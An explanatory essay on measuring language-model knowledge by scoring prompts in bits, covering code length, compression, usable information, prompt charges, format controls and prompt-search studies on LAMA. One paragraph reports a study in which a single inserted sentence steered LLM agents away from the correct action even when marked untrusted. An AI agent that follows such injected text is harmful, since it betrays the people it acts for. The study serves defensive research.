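# Scoring prompts in bits to find out what language models know

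## How a prompt is scored in bits

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people mostly judge them by asking questions and grading the replies. A model's task accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly.

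Another kind of measurement uses the model's probabilities instead of its replies. An experimenter picks a target text and computes the probability the model gives it, then puts a prompt (a question, a hint, a few worked examples) before the text and computes the probability again. If the probability has risen, the prompt helped the model predict the target, and the natural unit for measuring how much it helped is the bit.

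### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI described in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its tokenizer splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns". At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) works through a short passage about scientists who find a herd of unicorns in the Andes. After "the unicorns spoke perfect", GPT-2 XL gives "English" a probability of about 65%, "Spanish" 18% and "Latin" 2%.

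To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score a text that already exists, nobody draws anything. The text goes in, and at each position one reads off the probability of the token that does in fact come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole:

P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

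where the bar means "given". For the unicorn passage, 46 tokens and a marker for the end of the text, the product is about 4 × 10^−60.

Numbers like that are awkward to handle, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The code length of a text is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A text with probability 1/2 has a code length of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The unicorn passage takes 197 bits, spread unevenly across the text. The first "unic" had a probability of 0.04% and adds 11.4 bits. The "orns" after it was almost certain and adds less than a thousandth of a bit. When "unic" appears again in the second sentence, it has a probability of 31% and adds only 1.7 bits. The earlier text has made it easier to predict, and a prompt score measures this kind of drop in code length.

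### Why better prediction is shorter compression

The name "code length" is literal. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a file compressor, and the compressed file has almost exactly the length the formula gives.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the four-letter text "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible first letter, with widths equal to the letters' probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the segment from 0 to 0.45 and divides it in the same way. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 after A, which leaves the segment from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the remaining segment equals the product of all the probabilities. The encoder then writes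 enough binary digits to specify an interval wholly inside that segment, here the seven digits 0101010. A receiver with the same model recovers the letters by repeating the divisions and checking at each step which segment the number falls in.

The more probable a text is, the wider its segment and the fewer digits it takes to identify that segment. According to *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026), the shortest number that forces a given output is never shorter than the code length and always less than two bits longer. The unicorn passage would therefore fit into fewer than 200 bits, compared with 1,848 bits as plain text (231 characters at 8 bits each).

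That ratio of about a tenth is typical for language models. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), gzip, a common compression program, shrinks most text to about a third of its size, while language models with arithmetic coding reach roughly a tenth on text like Wikipedia. The language model figure assumes that the receiver already has the model. Delétang and colleagues also counted the model's parameters as part of the message. For a gigabyte of Wikipedia and Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the ratio from 8.9% to 1,409%.

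The average code length that a model gives to real text, per token or per character, is its cross-entropy. If Q(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, and real texts come from some distribution P, the expected cost in bits is

H(P, Q) = average over x drawn from P of −log2 Q(x)

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode text from the true distribution P using the model's predicted distribution Q, and it is smallest when Q equals P. That minimum is the entropy of P, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average. Training a language model lowers its cross-entropy on the training text, so Delétang and colleagues can describe it as training for maximum compression, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) can rank models by the bits they need to encode new text.

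### The prompt score

Write z for the target text and p for the prompt. The prompt score is the code length of the target without the prompt minus its code length with it, which simplifies to a single logarithm:

prompt score = log2 [ P(z | p) / P(z) ]

A score of b bits means that the prompt makes the target 2^b times as likely.

In an example with invented numbers, a model reads "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and gives the correct continuation, "Ouagadougou", a probability of 1/1024. The code length is 10 bits. Adding three lines in front that name other African countries and their capitals raises the probability to 1/4, making the answer 256 times as likely. The code length falls to 2 bits, so the three lines score 8 bits.

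Scores can also be negative. If the prompt is a false report that Burkina Faso has moved its government to another city, the probability of "Ouagadougou" might fall to 1/8192. Its code length is then 13 bits, and the prompt scores −3. A probability cannot exceed one, so no prompt can score more than the answer's original code length, here 10 bits, but scores have no lower limit. Pass points out that we cannot assume a model will ignore a misleading prompt.

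In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several models 450 tasks in which the right next action was fixed. They then added one sentence that pointed to a different action and recomputed the support for the right one. They measured support in log-odds, a close relative of the measure here, using natural logarithms instead of bits. Support fell by 2.08 when the sentence was labeled as coming from a trusted source, and still fell by 1.10 when the source was labeled untrusted.

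Statisticians know the formula as pointwise mutual information. *PromptNCE* (2026) explains that mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another, and that the pointwise version gives the amount for one specific pair, here one prompt and one target. A prompt score differs slightly from the textbook quantity, in which P(z) is an average over every prompt that might have occurred. The prompt score instead uses the probability the model gives when the place for the prompt is empty. Pass treats any fixed surroundings, such as a standing instruction, as part of the model, so that only the addition is scored. In the example, the words "The capital of Burkina Faso is" were present in both runs. Without them in the first run, "Ouagadougou" would have started out far less likely, and part of the score would have come from the question.

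The same subtraction works for many kinds of text. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, suggest judging a hint by comparing how well a model does on the problem with and without it. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) treats a short text as a summary of a longer one to the extent that it makes the longer one easier for the model to predict.

### How the score differs from accuracy

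A prompt score varies by degree, while an accuracy test marks each answer as right or wrong. In the example, the three lines raised the probability of the correct answer to 1/4. If another city still has a probability of 1/2, a model that gives its most likely answer will be wrong both with and without the prompt, so its accuracy will not change.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much this finer scale helps in comparing models. For each of 30 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), they divided the spread of scores among different models by the random variation in one model's score near the end of its training, once using the usual grade and once using the code length of the correct answer. For models with 1 billion parameters, switching to code length raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to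 41.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). Gains were largest where small models could hardly solve anything, so their grades were all near the bottom while their code lengths still differed.

Computing the score also requires no sampling. Estimating an answer's probability as 1/1024 from a model's written replies would take several thousand replies. Computing that probability directly takes one pass over the text, and a prompt score takes two.

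The model doesn't have to be able to answer questions. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would, but its probabilities are as well defined as any other model's. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason. Accuracy tests suit post-trained models, and it is unclear what Hongler and Emil call explicit knowledge, the things a model can answer when asked, would amount to in a base model. Post-training can complicate the score because many current models write out a chain of reasoning first, and the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning they wrote. The simple formula fits a model that answers at once.

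The method has two requirements, and the first is an exact target text. A grader can accept "6", "six" and "The answer is six", but each of these strings has its own code length. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) splits the code length of a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts: giving one of the listed options at all (format), choosing the right one (decision), and wording it exactly as the target does (rendering). Accuracy depends only on the decision. For an untrained model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a correct answer took about 135 bits to encode, and 95 of them were format. A prompt can therefore save many bits by conveying what an answer should look like.

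The other requirement is access to the probabilities, which has become harder to get for commercial models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what these models' APIs return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Claude has never had it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 that responded returned probabilities.

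When closed models return probabilities, these are usually for text the model has just written, but a prompt score needs the probabilities of text the experimenter has chosen. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), no closed model is known to have supplied these since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21. Work of this kind therefore relies mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With closed models, researchers can instead estimate probabilities from repeated replies, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this loses the advantage of reading them in a single pass.

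### Length, tokens and characters

Code lengths add up along a text, so longer texts allow larger scores. A prompt that saves a tenth of a bit on each character of a 1,000-character document scores 100 bits, while the best possible prompt for "Ouagadougou" scored 10 bits. Scores for two prompts on the same target with the same model are directly comparable because the target's length is the same. Comparing scores across different targets requires dividing by some measure of length.

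Bits per token are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to train very small models, reports that a token covers about 2.4 bytes of text on average (a byte is one character of plain English) with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and about 3.7 with a vocabulary of 8,192. Suppose two models, one with each vocabulary, both need 1,250 bits for the same 1,000 bytes. They compress the text equally well, but the first needs 3.0 bits per token and the second 4.6, because the second's tokenizer splits the text into fewer tokens. Both need 1.25 bits per byte, or per character. The unicorn passage works out at 0.85 bits per character for GPT-2 XL.

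Outside English, a text's byte count can be much higher than its character count. A Khmer character usually takes three bytes (*Apples to Apples?*, 2026), so bits per byte look artificially low for Khmer. Bits per character look artificially high for Chinese, because one Chinese character carries far more meaning than a Latin letter.

The tokenizer still affects the score when models are compared in bits per byte. Suppose two untrained models each give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. Each token takes 10 bits with a vocabulary of 1,024 and 13 bits with a vocabulary of 8,192, which is about 4.2 and 3.5 bits per byte on the *Parameter Golf* figures. The second model looks better, though neither has learned anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo trace this advantage to the tokenizer, which has already turned common strings into single tokens, and they prove that no measure can remove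 it without giving up some other desirable property. Prompt scores avoid this particular problem, because a model that treats all tokens alike gives the target the same code length with or without the prompt and so scores zero whatever its vocabulary.

### Where the bits come from

In the invented example, three lines about other countries earned 8 bits. A prompt that said "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" would push the probability close to one and score almost the full 10 bits, even with a model that had never come across the country.

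Pass takes this to its limit with a target of random tokens and a prompt that contains them in a form the model will copy. Twenty tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary have a code length of roughly 312 bits. The prompt is credited with nearly all of them, although nobody would say it had brought out something the model knew. Pass thinks the measure is working properly here, since it gives the number of bits needed to describe whatever target one has declared.

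The three lines about other countries look like a fairer test because they never mentioned Ouagadougou, but they did show that the next word should be an African capital. A model that could list all 54 capitals but had no idea which belonged to Burkina Faso would give each a probability of 1/54, and that alone accounts for 4.2 of the 8 bits. The formula combines all of this into one number, so a good score can't show whether the model already knew something or got it from the prompt.

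## What a score in bits can say about knowledge

Separating what a model knew from what a prompt told it requires a definition of knowledge. Hongler and Emil offer two. A model's explicit knowledge is what it will answer correctly, with reasonably high probability, when someone asks it a question and samples a reply. Replies to the question of how many legs an ant has will differ in wording, but most will contain the number 6, so the fact is explicit. A model's implicit knowledge is everything an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities. Sampling a reply is one such algorithm, so all explicit knowledge is also implicit. Implicit knowledge that is not explicit is a candidate for latent knowledge, meaning information a model holds that its ordinary answers do not show.

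### What sampling misses

Part of the remainder is easy to find. Hongler and Emil point out that chatbots cannot correctly state their own cross-entropy on the sentence "what is your name", although a short program with access to the probabilities can compute it. In principle, one could estimate the figure by counting how often the sentence turns up in replies. This fails in practice because, as *Cognitive Training for Language Models* explains, it takes on the order of 1/P samples to see a text with probability P even once, and P typically shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The unicorn passage, with probability 4 × 10^−60, would take about 2.5 × 10^59 samples.

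The argument shows that probabilities contain information nobody could get from replies, but not that the information is about ants, capitals, or anything else outside the model. Tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one make a better case, because a model can give correct solutions higher probabilities than incorrect ones and still fail to write a correct one when asked. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* also describes a test for single statements. The test compares the statement's probability after the words "The following statement is true" with its probability after "The following statement is false", and the larger gives the verdict. It works for a base model that cannot hold a conversation. It also works when post-training has taught a model to refuse a question that its base version could have answered, so the written reply reveals nothing about what the model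 knows.

The same paper measures a hint's value by how much it raises the log-probability of a reference solution to a question. In base-2 logarithms, this increase is the hint's prompt score, with the question present in the runs with and without the hint. The model doesn't have to explain why the hint helped. This is an advantage because such explanations don't yield a reliable number.

Very small token probabilities are noisy. In games that reward models according to code lengths, players could earn large rewards from meaningless differences between these probabilities, so *Cognitive Training for Language Models* recommends setting a minimum probability. The same noise can distort prompt scores. If one token of the answer has a probability of one in a billion without the hint, up to 30 bits of the score depend on an estimate that may be mostly noise.

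### Why the definition needs a limit on computation

Hongler and Emil put no limit on the algorithm that extracts implicit knowledge. If a model can tell whether a chess move is legal, an algorithm could find perfect play by searching the tree of all possible continuations and consulting the model about each move. Hongler and Emil therefore count perfect chess as part of the model's implicit knowledge, even if the model plays badly. Another of their examples is coloring a network with three colors so that no two linked points match, which counts whenever such a coloring exists and the model can recognize a valid one. In both cases nearly all the computation is in the search, and by the same standard a printed rulebook would contain implicit knowledge of perfect chess.

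*Cognitive Training for Language Models* adds "given a fixed computation budget" to both definitions. This rules out perfect chess, but what counts as knowledge then depends on the budget, and the definitions don't specify its size. Computing a prompt score takes only two passes over a text, while finding the prompt that makes a given text most likely, which the same paper turns into a game, can take vastly more computation. Pass's measure for reasoning models adds the logarithm of the amount of computation to the code length, so it penalizes computation instead of capping it.

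### Usable information

An older paper, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), builds limits on computing power into the measure of information itself. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's definition, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

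Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules available to the observer. A rule f takes an input x, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of y. The best average code lengths the family can achieve, without the input and with it, are

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log2 f[∅](y) over all rules f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log2 f[x](y) over all rules f in V

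and the usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must meet a condition called optional ignorance. For any prediction that some rule in V can make, V must also contain a rule that makes that prediction for every input. The observer can then always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible rule.

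If no rule in V can break the cipher, the encrypted messages have close to zero usable bits about the plans, and decrypting them raises that number. So computation can create usable information, even though in Shannon's theory processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else. In the chess example, a position determines the best move, but most of that information is not usable if V contains only rules that a particular model can compute in one pass.

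A prompt score concerns one prompt and one target, so the relevant version of the theory is the pointwise one, due to Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They fine-tune one copy of a model (train it a little further) to predict labels from inputs, which gives g′, and another copy to predict the same labels from an empty string, which gives g. For an input x with label y, the pointwise information is

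PVI(x → y) = −log2 g[∅](y) + log2 g′[x](y)

The average of this value over examples held back from training estimates I_V. Individual values can be negative, and some of the most negative belonged to mislabeled examples. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English, "Cynthia chewed" is labeled unacceptable and had one of the lowest values, −3.5 bits.

The formula looks like a prompt score, but Ethayarajh and colleagues train a separate model for each condition, while a prompt score uses a single model. Nobody has trained that model to make the best possible guess from a blank, so part of a high score may reflect a poor guess in the blank condition, which almost any prompt would have improved. Optional ignorance also fails, which is why a misleading prompt can produce negative scores even on average. Despite these differences, *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable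 Information In-Context-ly* (2023) applies the pointwise measure to prompted models. In forecasting, *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses a conditional form to measure what a text adds once the forecaster has the numbers, much as a hint's value is what it adds to the question.

In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, usable information, measured in bits, mostly tracked accuracy, but it also revealed a deterioration during training that accuracy hardly registered. They trained four models on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model that extracted the most usable information was also the most accurate. The two measures also agreed on single examples. The examples that BERT, an early language model from Google, got right averaged 3.03 bits more than those it got wrong, and its predictions began to go wrong at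 around 0.5 bits on three different datasets. But by the tenth pass through the training data, usable information had fallen to its lowest point while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models were assigning less probability to the right label long before they started predicting the wrong one. Detecting this decline is useful, but it doesn't show that the models had hidden knowledge.

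Usable bits can also come from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. In a hate speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use to predict the label. A model that only detected those words would do well on the dataset.

### High scores without knowledge

A limit on computation stops the result of a long search from being counted as the model's own knowledge, but it doesn't stop a prompt from supplying the answer. Pass's random string is the extreme case, since it scores nearly its full code length once a prompt contains it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to an experimental version in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They put a single vector, a list of numbers that occupies one token's position, in front of a text. They then adjusted the numbers, leaving the model unchanged,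 until the model predicted the text as well as possible.

With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector saved an average of 4,866 bits for passages from old books, which the model had very likely seen in training. It saved 4,769 bits for fan fiction published after the model's release and 4,541 for words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The savings were about the same for all three, so the score reflected how much the vector could hold and almost nothing about what the model knew.

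Such bits can also appear in the score when the target is a real achievement. Pass imagines a model that proves a conjecture of Erdős without any help. Someone inserts a random string into the proof as inert text, which leaves the proof valid, and then supplies the string in a prompt. The prompt's score includes almost all of the string's code length, although the prompt contributed nothing to the mathematics. Where a program can check the result, Pass proposes using the checker's verdict as the target, since a verdict cannot be padded. For other texts, Pass suggests having a language model reword the target before scoring, in the hope that this removes padding while a substantive idea in the prompt still helps. This second proposal has not been tested.

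*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a text into a random part, which an observer with limited computing power cannot predict, and a structural part, which such an observer can learn. It calls the amount of structural information epiplexity. A configuration file full of randomly generated access keys has a lot of random information and almost no epiplexity. A prompt score adds up both kinds of bits without distinguishing them.

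A short code length doesn't guarantee that the model predicts the text correctly. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a class of Transformers, the design behind most language models. If such a model predicts even one text accurately and confidently, there is another text that it gets wrong but that still has very low perplexity (2 to the power of the average bits per token). This can happen because one wrong token in a long text barely changes the average.

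### Charging for the prompt

The vector experiment also suggests a remedy. For Llama 3.2 1B, the vector consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, which makes 32,768 bits in all, and it saved 2,265 bits on random words. Anyone who had to transmit the vector along with the text would have done far better to transmit the text alone. The net score applies this charge to prompts in general. If b(p) is the number of bits needed to specify the prompt p, then

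net score = prompt score − b(p)

The code for prompts has to be prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver can then tell where the prompt stops and the target starts. By a theorem called Kraft's inequality, the lengths in any such code satisfy

sum over all prompts p of 2^−b(p) ≤ 1

Short codewords are therefore scarce, and a code that makes some prompts cheap has to make others expensive.

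From this one can derive how far luck, or a search through any number of prompts, is able to push the net score. Suppose that the unprompted model already describes the target perfectly, in the sense that the target z is a random draw from the unprompted distribution P(z). For any one prompt, the ratio P(z | p) / P(z) then has an average of at most 1, because the P(z) cancels:

sum over z of P(z) × [ P(z | p) / P(z) ] = sum over z of P(z | p) ≤ 1

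The next step is to add up the ratios for all prompts, giving each a weight of 2^−b(p):

W(z) = sum over p of 2^−b(p) × P(z | p) / P(z)

The weights sum to at most 1, so W also has an average of at most 1. That makes it what Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages no more than one if the hypothesis under test is true. Markov's inequality turns an e-value into a test. It says that such a quantity reaches 2^c with a probability of at most 2^−c. Now if some prompt saves b(p) + c bits or more, its ratio is at least 2^(b(p) + c), and after weighting, this one term is already enough to bring W up to 2^c. It follows that

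chance that any prompt saves b(p) + c bits or more ≤ 2^−c

The chance is below one in a million for a net score of 20 bits. This bound covers all prompts at once, so it holds for whichever prompt a search finds.

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the corresponding result for coin tosses, where the chance of compressing the record by more than k bits is smaller than 2^−k. This holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, and the same condition applies to scoring prompts. Someone who has seen the data can always design a code that represents the observed sequence as "1". Likewise, an experimenter who has read the answers can assign a short codeword to a prompt that lists them all, so that the prompt counts as only a few bits.

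For example, a prompt that takes 100 bits to encode might save 3 bits on each of 1,000 facts, with each fact scored in a separate run. The total saving is 3,000 bits and the net score is 2,900. The prompt can't have contained the answers, because it has only a tenth of a bit per fact. Nearly all of the saving must come from the way the model already works.

The deduction for specifying the prompt can far exceed the raw score on a small test. Used on one fact, the same prompt would have a net score of −97. The three lines of African capitals that scored 8 bits would also end up far below zero, because they take much more than 8 bits to specify. A negative net score is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. To get a positive score, an experimenter needs either many targets that share a prompt or a prompt that takes few bits to specify. Such a prompt can still be long, because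 an experimenter who fixes a list of 1,024 candidate prompts in advance can specify any of them with 10 bits.

Pass notes that a one-token trigger may raise the probability of a long text by hundreds of bits, much as a short key unlocks a long encrypted message. A single token can't hold that much information, so the information must have been in the model, and the high net score is correct. Memorization tests that look for the shortest prompt able to produce a text rely on the same reasoning.

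The inequality assumes that the target is a random draw from the unprompted distribution. Real targets are not, so a high net score refutes a hypothesis that few people would have believed. For example, twenty random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary take about 312 bits in a code that gives every token the same length. GPT-2 assigns most of its probability to text that resembles its training data, so it might need 400 bits for the same string. If a prompt contains the string and its length is measured with the simpler code, the net score could be nearly 88 bits although the model knows nothing about the string. Measuring the prompt with the model's own code lengths prevents this, because the string then takes about as many bits in the prompt as in the target.

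### Separating content from format

Even if the score subtracts the right number of bits for the prompt, the bits that come from the model may have little to do with the facts. The 100-bit prompt in the illustration could just tell the model to answer in one or two words. That would make every short answer easier to predict, including the wrong ones, and the net score would still be 2,900.

Research on worked examples suggests that a prompt can make certain words much more probable whatever they mean. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models mainly pick up the format. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that when the examples carried nonsense labels such as "foo", "bar" and "vex", the model put between 42% and 67% of its probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the meaningful word "dog". It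 also reports that accuracy fell to 12% or less when all the examples shared one label.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a related result for two models that take audio as input. Giving each example clip the label of another clip did not change how often the models answered in the required format, but it did hurt transcription, where there is no short list of possible answers to learn from the examples. A prompt can teach a model the form of an answer, and often the range of possible answers, even when every example is mislabeled.

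The control for this is to score false answers too. For each question, the experimenter picks a false answer a′ that matches the true answer a in type, length and familiarity. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) uses matching of this sort inside prompts: a worked example that correctly placed Henry Curtis in the Royal Navy now puts him in the United States Marine Corps, which is false but just as plausible to someone who doesn't know. For the control, the false answers serve as targets, and one subtracts their gain:

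content gain = prompt score for a − prompt score for a′

Any effect the prompt has on answers of that type in general appears in both terms and cancels, leaving the change in the log-odds between the true answer and the false one.

In the invented example, three lines about other African capitals raised the probability of "Ouagadougou" from 1/1024 to 1/4, a gain of 8 bits. Suppose they also raise the probability of "Bamako", the capital of Mali, from 1/2048 to 1/128, a gain of 4 bits. The content gain is then 8 − 4 = 4 bits. If "Bamako" had also gained 8 bits, the content gain would be zero, and the three lines would have conveyed only that some African capital would come next.

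The inequality for the net score doesn't cover this difference of two scores. The inequality applies only to proper probabilities, so one has to treat each pair as a choice between two options and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Ouagadougou's rescaled probability is then 2/3 before the prompt and 32/33 after it, which saves 0.54 bits, whereas the log-odds moved by 4. If 1,000 pairs each behaved like this, the saving would be about 540 bits, or 440 after subtracting 100 bits for the prompt. That is much less than 2,900, but an instruction about format could not have produced it.

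The charge and the control rule out different prompts. A prompt that lists all 1,000 answers passes the control because it favors true answers over false ones, but it is too long to pass the charge. An instruction about format is short enough to pass the charge but gains nothing under the control. Some prompts pass both without showing the knowledge in question. Suppose the model is asked for capitals, each false answer is another city in the same country, and the prompt tells the model to name the largest city. The instruction is short and favors the right answer wherever the capital is also the largest city, but the bits come from what the model knows about population. False answers matched for size would reveal this, but experimenters can only match the features they think of.

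Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change the question. *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (2022) compares the probability of the same answer after a correct description of a relation and after a contradictory one, such as "is the subclass of" and "is the parent class of". The method counts the model's knowledge of a fact as false when the ratio of the first probability to the second falls below a threshold. The threshold is usually less than 1, which means the answer must be less probable after the correct wording than after the contradictory one. Because the answer doesn't change, researchers don't need to find a false answer of equal length and familiarity. They do need two equally natural wordings, since the answer may have followed one of them more often in the training data.

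## Experiments that search for the best prompt

A model that answers a question wrongly may not know the fact, or it may know the fact but need the question worded differently. A test that asks about each fact in only one way can't distinguish these cases, so its score is a lower bound on what the model knows. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that a model might learn Obama's birthplace from the sentence "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" and still fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in". Better prompts should raise the lower bound, and researchers developed increasingly powerful methods of searching for them. Scores rose a great deal, but partly because the prompts had picked up information during the search.

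### Facts with a blank

Most of this work used LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. Each relation has a handwritten template, in this case "[X] was born in ___". The tester inserts the subject and checks whether the model's most probable word for the blank is the right object. The relevant part of LAMA has 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, and every object is a single token.

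These experiments usually used BERT, which fills in a blank from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token. This makes little difference for one-token answers, because their code length comes from the probability BERT assigns them at the blank.

With the handwritten templates, the smaller version of BERT completed 31.1% of the facts. To generate alternatives, Jiang and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting the two into a template. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". They also paraphrased templates by machine-translating them into German and back. They then measured each candidate's accuracy on a separate set of training facts. Using the best template for each relation raised accuracy to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many templates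 raised it to 39.6%.

Some of the improvements came from tiny changes. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points. A paraphrase could also correct the model's answer without improving its score in bits. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT's first choice was Intel, with a log-probability of −1.06, ahead of Microsoft at −2.21. After "DirectX is created by", Microsoft fell very slightly to −2.23 but came first because Intel dropped to −2.30.

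LAMA's answers are also badly skewed. More than half of the native-language facts have French as their object, and someone who always gave the most common object for each relation would score 22.0% on the whole test. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed a second accuracy that gives every distinct object equal weight, under which this strategy scores 2.2%. Much of the improvement turned out to have been on common answers. By the second measure, the best single templates scored the same as the handwritten ones (22.8%), and the weighted combination scored 26.6%.

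### A search guided by gradients

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up the requirement that a prompt should be a sentence. Their program places five or seven free tokens between the subject and the blank, and it chooses them with the help of up to 1,000 training facts per relation:

1. All the free tokens start out as placeholders.
2. The program runs the model on a batch of training facts. For one free position, it computes how the log-probability of the right answers would respond to small changes in the input vector, the list of numbers that represents a token to the model. This response is the gradient.
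3. It multiplies the gradient by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The products estimate how much each token would help, and the program keeps a shortlist of the best.
4. It runs the model with each token on the shortlist, using another batch of facts, and keeps the token that makes the right answers most probable.
5. After many rounds of this, it returns the prompt that did best on facts held back from the search.

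With the shortlist, the program doesn't have to run the model tens of thousands of times for each replacement. The search maximizes the average prompt score. The code length of the answers without a prompt is fixed, so the prompt that makes the answers most probable also saves the most bits.

AutoPrompt reached 43.3% on LAMA. For the relation between athletes and their positions, it found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", an ungrammatical prompt made up largely of sports terms. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. They preferred prompts to the main alternative, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, because the classifier has its own parameters and can learn the task itself. To keep the prompts from learning the task in a similar way, they banned proper nouns and the training answers from the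 free tokens.

They also tested whether BERT was recalling facts from training or extracting them from the text it was given. When a sentence stating the fact came before the prompt, accuracy was 90.7%. They then falsified the sentences, for example by changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted the false object as correct. BERT's accuracy fell to 56.4%, while a model built only to extract relations from text scored about 58% in both conditions. A good part of BERT's accuracy on the true sentences therefore came from facts it had learned in training.

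### Prompts optimized on untrained models

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) extended the search beyond real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the input vectors directly, so the result need not correspond to any word. In their test, it scored 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's prompts. They then asked whether the 6.4-point gain meant that BERT held more facts than previously thought.

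The facts used in the search can help predict the test facts, even though the two sets don't overlap. Zhong and colleagues showed this with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses no language model and only counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each object in the training facts. It scored 24.6% overall and 59.6% on the "member of" relation, apparently because it had learned to answer "FIFA" for any name containing "football". It also learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

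The same searches were also run on a network with BERT's design and random parameters, to test whether a prompt could learn such patterns too. This network had not been trained on any text, so every fact it completed correctly must have come from the search. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on it, compared with 50.8% on the trained BERT with the same test facts. On untrained networks with three other designs, OptiPrompt scored between 16.9% and 19.6%. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the untrained BERT.

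That zero doesn't rule out that AutoPrompt's search itself contributes to its scores. A random network is hard to search, and a trained one gives the search many more ways to produce a chosen word. When Zhong and colleagues randomized only BERT's token vectors and kept the rest of the trained network, AutoPrompt got 57.5% on the relation between places and continents. Every correct answer was "Antarctica", which is the right answer for 72% of that relation's facts. On the fully trained BERT, six of AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. With one of them, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", the model answered "bishop" for every office-holder in the test.

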